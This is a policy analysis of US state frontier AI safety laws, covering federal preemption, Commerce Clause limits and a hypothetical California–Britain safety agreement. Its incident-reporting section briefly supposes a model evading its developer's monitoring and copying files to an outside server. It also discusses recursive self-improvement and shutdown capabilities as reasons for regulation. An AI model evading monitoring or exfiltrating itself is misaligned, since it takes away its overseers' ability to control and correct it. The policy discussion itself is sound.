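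The proposal's main flaw was that it would have treated signing the European code as compliance. If a company signed the code and then broke it, California's attorney general would have had nothing to enforce. The company would have answered only to the European Commission, which could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026. California would also have had to rely on a code that Europeans could weaken without consulting the state.

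The Assembly amended SB 53 heavily on 5 September, less than four weeks after the letter, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law that Newsom signed does not mention the European code. OpenAI got a much narrower version of its federal request. SB 53 recognises federal laws, regulations and guidance only for incident reports, and it does not recognise a company's own agreement with an agency.

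The idea returned the next year in a bill that OpenAI supported, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would have protected developers from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a report on each model. Developers could have met those conditions by agreeing "to be bound by" the EU's safety requirements or by complying with another state's similar framework. Anthropic backed a rival bill, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the one OpenAI supported was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on liability. Both companies later supported SB 315, which has no European option and no liability shield.

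These two attempts show that a legislature can recognise foreign rules with a clause of a few lines. They also suggest why legislators might hesitate, since in both cases the clause came from a company that would have benefited from it.

### The legislators' letter on pacing

On 3 September 2026, five legislators behind the three laws called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which none of the laws requires (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The developers would negotiate the framework among themselves, and outsiders would be able to verify compliance. It would be intended to slow the development of more capable models until safety research had caught up.

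The attack on Hugging Face prompted the letter. OpenAI was also unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level the company calls "critical" for cybersecurity, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The signatories were Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois. They wrote that the framework would not replace action by states, the federal government or other countries, but that the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

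The letter has no legal force. It sets no deadline and does not specify what pace is too fast, who would handle verification or what would happen to a company that refused. Competitors that agree to slow down can also face antitrust claims, as the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance found, and a request from five legislators does not protect them. A state law that ordered and supervised the arrangement might offer some protection, but the signatories did not propose one.

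The signatories also wrote as individual legislators, not for an organisation of states. No formal interstate body for AI safety appears to exist. All three states belong to the U.S. Climate Alliance, but its work is limited to climate. None of the AI laws creates a joint regulator or a shared administrator like the company that runs California and Quebec's carbon auctions.

The regulators may find it hard to exchange information. New York's office can pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include another state and perhaps a foreign government. California and Illinois list the federal government and state agencies among the permitted recipients, but do not mention other states or countries.

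## Can Washington override state AI safety laws?

Congress can override state AI safety laws by passing a statute, but the president cannot do so by executive order. Donald Trump has told federal officials to challenge such laws in court, withhold money from states that keep them and look for federal rules that might displace them. By the end of November 2026, none of this had produced a court ruling against a state AI law, though Colorado had weakened its law during a lawsuit that the Justice Department joined. Congress has debated several ways to block state laws since 2025 but enacted none, and the greatest threat to the states is still a statute that stops them from going further than federal law does.

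### The December 2025 order

In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. California had the most at stake, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

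An executive order is an instruction to federal staff. It can displace state law only if the president already has the power to do so, usually from Congress. Congress gave the president that kind of power over sanctions on Burma, which is why Massachusetts lost its boycott in *Crosby*. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI. Trump told his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if his order could preempt them. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks after the order, and developers had to obey it.

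The order's funding provisions have more practical force. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws. States on that list would lose their share of any money left in a $42 billion federal broadband programme after the networks are paid for. He also told other agencies to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have no such law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Such an agreement could suspend a state's commitment without a vote to repeal the law.

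These conditions are legally doubtful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the grant's purpose. Congress did not mention AI regulation when it created the broadband programme in 2021, so a state could argue that the president invented the condition. California's entire share of the programme was only about $1.9 billion, and the state spends more than $300 billion a year. A poorer state might find the money harder to refuse.

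### Federal agencies

A valid federal regulation can displace state law, so federal agencies could in principle override state AI laws even though the president cannot. Trump's order gave tasks to two agencies.

Trump's order told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding, within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order bears most directly on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because they mostly require reporting and disclosure. But Congress gave the FCC power only over communication by wire and radio, and the agency would have to persuade a court that this includes the safety of AI models. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such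 statutes for themselves and not defer to the agency, which makes a broad reading of the FCC's power harder to defend.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive customers if it requires the company's model to alter truthful answers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement also does not bind judges. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would not apply to the frontier laws, because they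 do not regulate what a model tells its users.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

Unlike the frontier laws, Colorado's 2024 law addressed "algorithmic discrimination". It required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to guard against it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

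The Justice Department (2026) based its challenge to Colorado's AI law on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits when a government may treat people differently by race or sex. It objected that the law made companies prevent unequal results for different groups, even unintended ones, and that it exempted algorithms that discriminate to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

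xAI made broader claims. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it described AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression", language that suits an argument about free speech. It also claimed that Colorado was regulating companies outside the state and burdening interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

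No judge has ruled on any of these claims. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a magistrate judge approved a deal between xAI and Colorado's attorney general on 27 April. xAI agreed not to request an injunction until the state had finished writing its detailed rules, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after a decision on that request. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May. It no longer requires companies to prevent discriminatory results or carry out impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when AI has helped make an important decision about them, and people can ask for a human review.

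The replacement law takes effect in January 2027. Its rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), so the next stage of xAI's case had not yet begun.

The Justice Department's lawsuit was probably only one of several reasons Colorado's legislature acted. The state had already postponed its law once, technology companies and some consumer advocates disliked it, and Polis had set up a group to rewrite it the previous autumn. The legislature's deadline was the law's own effective date, 30 June 2026. A federal suit may therefore help weaken a state law without a judgment, at least where the state's leaders have doubts about it. California's leaders have shown fewer doubts about SB 53 than Colorado's did about their law.

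The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the year's federal moves mentions the department's suit against Colorado but none against California, New York or Illinois over those laws. The equal protection argument would be of little use against them, since they do not require companies to consider race or sex.

A free speech argument would fit better. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make AI companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the frontier laws make companies publish their safety plans. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because the reports forced them to express views on controversial subjects. California could answer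 that a safety plan is mostly factual, and that courts give states more freedom to require factual statements about a product. That answer is weaker for passages where a company must explain how much risk it considers acceptable.

xAI has also challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to describe their training data. A judge refused to block the law, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in April 2026, according to Jenner & Block. That case could show how much an AI company can be made to disclose before a court ever considers SB 53.

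### Can one state regulate a national market?

The order also directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts infer from this power that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.

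The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so almost all the farmers who would have to rebuild their barns were outside California. They estimated that complying would raise their costs by about 9 per cent. They also said that meat from one pig goes to buyers in many states, so California's rule would in practice govern farms whose customers were mostly in other states.

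The Supreme Court ruled for California 5–4. The producers had conceded that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, but they argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that argument.

The justices disagreed about a second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Two accepted the test in such cases but found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the producers try to prove their claim. Six justices therefore accepted the test, and a company could use it to challenge a state AI law.

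That company would have some good arguments. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily keep a separate version for Illinois. Its safety plan covers the model wherever people use it. If one state demands an audit, customers in the other 49 help pay for it, though they had no vote on the law. Each state could also make different demands.

The states have good arguments that their AI safety laws do not discriminate against out-of-state developers. The laws apply the same revenue and computing thresholds to every developer, wherever it is based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 is hard to describe as protecting local companies from outsiders. New York and Illinois regulate mostly out-of-state developers, but that is not discrimination either. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court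 upheld a ban on oil refiners owning petrol stations in Maryland even though every refiner was from another state.

The local benefit is also easier to defend than in the pork case. States routinely protect residents from threats like mass death or a crippling cyberattack, whereas California's voters were partly concerned with the treatment of animals in Iowa. A challenger could argue that requiring companies to publish a plan does little to prevent a catastrophe, but the requirement is also a small burden, and OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to call it excessive after supporting the Illinois law. The shared wording of the three laws further weakens the complaint about a patchwork, which would have been stronger if New York had kept its original bill, with its different definition of a covered model.

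The duties that concern internal use are more open to legal challenge. California's pork rule was a condition for selling meat in the state, whereas SB 53 also makes developers report on risks from models they use only inside the company. Such a model might run in a Texas data centre and may never reach a Californian customer. California can answer that a model that escapes its developer's control could do harm anywhere, but a judge might want a closer connection to the state.

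Congress can settle this, because the dormant Commerce Clause limits states only until Congress decides otherwise. It can forbid state AI laws that the courts would allow, and it can authorise laws that they would strike down, provided it does so clearly.

### Congress tries and fails in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Budget bills can pass the Senate by simple majority, but their contents must concern federal money, so Republican senators rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funds. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

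*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new language by November. They hoped to add it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial". Trump signed his executive order soon afterwards.

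The White House followed with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, which again sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". It was a request to Congress and had no legal force. The December order required the proposal to spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk.

### From a three-year ban to a federal minimum

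In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most serious proposal so far, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. If the ban had taken effect in summer 2026 and covered existing laws, it would have lasted until 2029, after Illinois's audits are due to begin.

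Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. States could not impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in those three areas. They could still apply their general laws, protect children, set rules for the people and companies that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy.

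The bill would give the whole country something close to the Illinois law and bar states from legislating on the subject. How much of their existing laws survived might depend on how a court interpreted "new". California's whistleblower protections could have a better chance of surviving, because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas. Those protections would also matter more under the bill, which gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

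In September, Thune was negotiating a different bargain with fellow senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their bill would override state AI laws but let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in court. No state frontier law goes that far. The senators had not published any text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

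The Democrats' victory in the November elections changed the debate, because they take control of the House in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states may exceed it. The alternative is a ceiling, which stops states from exceeding the federal rule.

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within seven days. A federal ceiling would override the deadlines in all three states, while a floor would override only California's 15-day deadline and let New York and Illinois keep their 72-hour ones. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require a more detailed safety plan than federal law does but no audit, and someone would have to decide whether to compare how protective the two laws are as a whole or duty by duty.

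### Why a ceiling is the greatest threat

A lawsuit usually attacks one law in one state, and the government has to persuade judges that existing law forbids it. A funding condition works only if the state wants the money. A ceiling set by Congress would apply in every state at once, and challengers would have little basis to contest it, because developing and selling AI models across the country is plainly interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate. The ceiling would also outlast the president who signed it, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day.

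A ceiling would especially damage a promise that a state makes because Washington has abandoned one. When Trump left the Paris Agreement, California's climate laws remained in force. With a ceiling in place, a later administration could drop an international AI commitment and enforce the federal statute weakly, and the states could not step in. New York faced a similar problem in its climate case, where two judges held that the EPA's decision to stop regulating greenhouse gases did not return authority over the subject to the states.

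Even a federal ceiling on state AI safety rules would probably leave states some power over AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would preserve general state laws, and California is using two such laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But these laws mostly let a state respond after something has gone wrong, so they would be a poor substitute for requiring developers to assess a model's risks before release.

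For now, a ceiling looks difficult to pass. Congress cancelled California's vehicle waivers by simple majority in 2025 because those rules needed federal permission. It cannot use that shortcut against state AI laws, which don't need permission. A ceiling would have to pass a Democratic House and, in most circumstances, win 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could veto a floor, and he has asked for a law that forbids the stricter state rules a floor would protect. The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to start again.

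The state laws will therefore most likely stay in force in 2027 without clear federal approval. A serious AI incident could change that quickly by making a national law urgent enough for Democrats to accept a limit on state rules in return for strong federal powers. One such power, which the senators discussed in September, is the power to block a release.

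## Could California carry an international AI safety commitment?

California could probably align its AI safety rules with another country's. If it amended state law, it could also exchange incident reports with a foreign government and accept foreign auditors' work. A deal with a foreign government to limit how powerful AI models become would probably fail in court, and might not achieve much even if it survived. Existing international AI commitments also give a state much less to uphold than the Paris climate agreement does. None is a binding treaty limiting frontier AI, and none contains a number that a state could adopt as its own target.

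### What there is to carry

Governments have issued a series of declarations since Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Companies made separate promises at the Seoul summit, and several governments linked their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

| Commitment | Main content | US position |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Countries recognise the risks of frontier AI and agree to study them together | Signed |
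| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Governments agree to cooperate on safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Signed |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Companies promise safety frameworks and limits on risk | American companies signed; the government is not a party |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Joint work on how to test models | Founding member and first chair |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused to sign, as did Britain |
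| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on access and adoption | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared testing methods, independent evaluation and incident alerts | Did not sign |

The signatories are countries, the European Union and companies, and none is a US state. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is a binding treaty, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit frontier models.

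The federal government has not left these arrangements the way it left the Paris Agreement, because the declarations are not binding and a president who dislikes one can stop acting on it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, says the summits also turned away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. A state that promised to uphold the New Delhi declaration would therefore be committing to little on catastrophic risk.

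The companies' Seoul commitments have more substance. The twenty signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. California, New York and Illinois have already turned part of this into law by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk, so they leave out the promise not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds one.

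CSIS cites a tracker that graded how well companies have kept their Seoul commitments, giving Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. The grades carry no penalty, but a state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. To that extent, states are already unintentionally enforcing an international commitment.

CSIS attributes the overlap to the same experts, companies and campaign groups working on several sets of rules at once. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired the group that drafted the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice. He also co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The overlap did not come from an agreement between governments. Alignment of this kind doesn't require a foreign government's signature, so it raises no question under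 the Compact Clause.

The network of safety institutes would be harder for a state to join usefully. It first met in San Francisco, but its members are national bodies and the EU. The American and British institutes had already signed their own memorandum in 2024, planning a joint test of a publicly accessible model and considering staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. California has no comparable testing body, so it would have little to offer the network.

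The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the newest commitment and the closest to what the states already do. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments include Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories promised to share information about incidents.

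Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. The wording supports that criticism, since developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

Newsom or his successor could announce that California supports the Paris Call, with as little legal risk as a climate pledge. But the signatories agreed to obey safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The federal government has no mandatory standards for frontier models, and a state agency is not a national authority. California would have to persuade the other signatories to recognize its standards, or apply them within the state without that recognition.

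### A hypothetical agreement with Britain

Britain is a natural partner for California because it signed the Paris Call, has its own AI Security Institute and already has a climate memorandum with the state. The UK Government text of that memorandum assigns the work to energy and environment officials, so an agreement on AI safety would have to involve different agencies and would almost certainly need a new document. California's 2025 memorandum with Denmark covers AI and cybersecurity, but officials expected it mainly to strengthen commercial and research ties, according to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech*.

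In this hypothetical, California and Britain sign a non-binding memorandum on AI safety that either can leave at any time, then take four steps, each more ambitious than the last. The scenario assumes that Britain has laws on incident reports and audits that California can match. It also assumes that Congress has not passed a law limiting how strict state AI rules can be, because such a law could block any of the steps.

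The president would probably object from the start. After Newsom signed the climate memorandum in February 2026, Trump called it "inappropriate" for the governor to make such agreements and for Britain to deal with him, according to E&E News' *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal ‘inappropriate’*. The remark had no legal effect on the memorandum, but it might still make a British government hesitate, because Britain needs Washington's goodwill on trade and defence far more than it needs California's on AI.

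### Step one: matching definitions of a critical safety incident

California and Britain could begin by requiring companies to report the same events. They might borrow from the EU's code of practice, under which developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI would then probably have had five days to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which it may not have had to report under California's current definition of a reportable incident.

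This step is legally safe because each legislature would amend its own law and could change it back, much as the New England states could with their matching bank laws in *Northeast Bancorp*. Foreign-affairs preemption is a remote risk, because California would only be deciding what companies must tell its own emergency agency. No confidential information would cross the Atlantic, and the state would need no expertise beyond what its own law already requires. Signatories of the Paris Call also recognised the value of classifying incidents the same way, so California would be carrying out part of that text.

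The difficulty would come when one side changed its definition. California could avoid a new vote each time by adopting Britain's definition "as amended", but it would then be letting a foreign parliament write part of its law. It would also lose its best defence, that each side acts independently.

California may soon align another definition with the EU's without talking to any foreign government. AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the state's computing threshold for frontier models to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the bill. The EU uses the same figure to identify the models it regulates most heavily. CSIS counted three models above California's current threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two figures, so the change would cover about six times as many models.

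### Step two: exchanging incident reports

Suppose a developer tells California that one of its models got around the company's monitoring and copied files to an outside server. British companies use the same model. A warning from California could let British officials look for the same behaviour before it caused damage. If the first incident happened in Britain, California would benefit from a British warning in the same way.

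Confidentiality law is the main obstacle. California's legislature would have to add foreign governments to the list of those allowed to receive the reports, and Britain would have to keep the reports secret too. Britain's freedom of information law already exempts confidential information from foreign states, which it defines to include any territory outside the United Kingdom, so a report from California should qualify.

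Federal export controls are a second problem, because sending controlled technical information abroad can require a federal licence, and the rules apply to government agencies as well as companies. A full report might contain such information if it explained how a model found a flaw in widely used software or helped someone design a weapon. California could instead send a shorter account that identified the model, what it did and how the developer stopped it, but left out anything that would help someone repeat the attack. This would be less useful to British engineers but would still work as a warning.

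The Compact Clause is less of a worry. The memorandum could say that each government will share what it chooses, whatever the other does, so the exchange need not be a bargain. Neither government would gain any power over companies. State health departments already exchange outbreak warnings through the World Health Organization's network on similar terms.

Foreign-affairs preemption matters more here than in step one. The federal government lost its case over the Quebec carbon market partly because it could not show that California had harmed American diplomacy. If a leaked report exposed a weakness in an American system, federal officials would have much better evidence of harm. California could reduce this risk by sending each report to Washington first, which its law already allows.

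The state would also need people who can judge which incidents matter. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It has begun to hire for this work, and its staff now includes Michael Chen, an Oxford researcher who helped write a major study of SB 53. AB 1 would also create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Britain's institute would still know far more about testing models, so California would depend heavily on its partner's technical judgement.

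### Step three: recognising each other's audits

Under this step, a developer that had passed a British audit could use it to meet a Californian duty, and vice versa. Companies would avoid paying for a second audit, and good auditors, who are scarce, could cover more models.

California does not yet require audits of frontier developers, but it is preparing for them. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. His expert panel recommends that the state require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). AB 1 would partly do this by placing evaluators inside the companies. If it passes, the legislature could add a clause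 that accepts foreign auditors who meet California's requirements. SB 53's equivalence provision covers only federal rules.

California's carbon market with Quebec is a helpful precedent under the Compact Clause, because California could accept British audits under its own regulation, as it does Quebec's allowances. It should also be able to make this conditional on Britain accepting Californian audits, since the New England bank laws also required equal treatment and were upheld.

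Oregon lost *Zschernig* because its judges had to decide whether Communist governments could be trusted. A California agency that rated whole countries' regulators, approving Britain's and rejecting China's, would be making a similar judgment and could be challenged on the same grounds. The legal risk would be lower if the agency assessed each auditor's independence, methods and access to the model, and applied the same test to firms from any country.

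Federal export controls could still stop foreign auditors from doing this work. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A similar order could prevent a British auditor from examining the models that most need an audit. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside California. Ordinary confidentiality is easier to manage, because a developer and an auditor can agree by contract on what information may leave the developer's premises.

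The weakest part of this step is the lack of agreement on what an audit should contain. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from the New York and California bills before they became law, while Illinois kept them. The EU's code lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. California would have to decide whether to count a model as audited if Britain had excused it from testing on such grounds. A cautious state would recognise particular test results, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and decide for itself whether the developer had complied with the law.

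### Step four: capping training runs if the other side does too

The agreement would probably fail at the last step, in which California and Britain would each forbid companies to train a model with more than 10^27 operations for as long as the other kept the same limit. That limit is ten times California's current threshold.

Each cap would depend on the other, which is one of the signs of a compact in *Northeast Bancorp*. If the two sides also promised to keep the limit for five years, California would give up its freedom to repeal its own law, so it could no longer use the argument that won the Quebec case. The state could reply that it had the power to do alone everything it was doing with Britain. But a mutual limit on a technology with obvious military uses looks more like arms control than like a carbon market. A judge might well call it a treaty, which Congress cannot authorise a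 state to make.

Foreign-affairs preemption would be at least as serious a problem, because California would be using its law to bargain for restraint by a foreign government. CSIS says the administration wants the United States to win the global AI race, particularly against China. That aim alone is too vague to displace state law, and Congress has not passed a statute forbidding a cap. But field preemption does not require such a statute, and federal officials could plausibly argue that California was slowing American companies while leaving Chinese ones alone.

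California would also need to know whether Britain was complying with the agreement. Computing use is easier to measure than a model's dangerousness, but outsiders cannot measure it without help from the company or its data centre. State inspectors have no powers in Britain, so California would have to rely on British officials, whose figures might be confidential.

A cap that didn't mention Britain would be much easier to defend, and California legislators have already proposed two kinds. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would make large developers publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing between safety, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also limit the share they use to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz adds that it would delay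 the use of new models for AI research and could lead to absolute limits on capability. A separate bill would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

A limit on the share of computing that companies spend on research would still let their research grow. Under a 40 per cent limit, a company with 100 units of computing could use 40 for research, and if it doubled its total to 200 units, it could use 80. A limit on the total amount, or on the speed of progress, would avoid this loophole but would be harder to set at the right level.

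Under SB 27, the state would decide how the limits change over time. In principle, it could tighten them after Britain acted, without having promised Britain anything. The two governments would get some of the benefit of a mutual cap while keeping separate laws. A court could still object if officials openly treated the limits as part of a bargain.

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has not committed to a cap. He promised to work with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Newsom's panel had also recommended the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Becerra did not mention that power, though he said he would go further where the evidence justified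 it.

### Why climate is an imperfect guide

When California cuts its carbon emissions, the climate benefits even if Texas does nothing. Some of the benefit can be lost, as it was when gas plants outside the north-eastern carbon market increased their output, but cuts by different states add up. Limits on AI capability may not add up in the same way, because one company that ignores them could cause the disaster the others were trying to prevent.

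Much depends on how the companies outside the limit behave. As an invented example, suppose that five companies train frontier models and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year.

- With no limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent.
- If California removed the risk from one company, the chance would be 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8 per cent.
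- If it removed the risk from four, only the fifth company's 2 per cent would remain.
- If the fifth company then took more risks to get ahead, and its own chance rose to 10 per cent, the world would be slightly worse off than with no limit.

In the first three cases, partial coverage works much as it does for emissions. Opponents of a state cap fear the last case. A company could also move its training elsewhere or get similar abilities from less computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending about $6 million on its R1 model, though CSIS notes that the training behind it seems to have cost much more.

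California has an advantage on AI that no state has on climate. Few companies can build the most capable models, and several of the leading ones have their headquarters in California, whereas no single state contains most of the world's emissions. California's law also applies to developers wherever their data centres are, so a company that sells in Los Angeles cannot escape it by training in Texas. Leaving the Californian market would cost a developer far more than an audit would, and New York and Illinois have similar laws.

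That leverage is weakest over models that a company keeps for itself. Recursive self-improvement, the problem that worries California's legislators most, would happen inside companies, and a developer that used a powerful model only to design the next one would have nothing to withdraw from sale. The state could threaten to restrict sales of the company's other products in California, but the purpose would be to control research that might take place in another state. A court could easily find that too great a burden on interstate commerce.

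The comparison with climate fits incident reports and audits better. Regulators learn something from each additional report, even if a rival company reports nothing, and auditors can find a fault in one model whether or not anyone audits the others. California could therefore get much of the value of steps one to three without worldwide participation.

AI also leaves less time than climate change, where the coalitions could miss a 2025 target and still hope to catch up by 2035. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as summer 2027. California's new legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January, and its ordinary bills usually take effect the following January. AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has urged the governor to call a special session or use existing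 powers. An agreement with Britain that required new laws on both sides would probably take even longer.

### What only the federal government can do

| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Requiring safety plans, incident reports and audits | States, unless Congress forbids it |
| Protecting whistleblowers and suing after an incident | States and the federal government |
| Testing models before release | Both, but only federal testers can use classified information |
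| Controlling exports of chips, software and models | Federal government |
| Deciding what AI the armed forces may use | Federal government |
| Negotiating and verifying limits in other countries | Federal government |

Export controls matter most for a cap on computing, because the most direct way to slow a foreign rival is to deny it advanced chips. California is home to several chip designers but cannot decide which countries they may sell to. It also cannot offer to relax an American export rule in return for a foreign government's promise, the kind of concession a serious negotiation might need.

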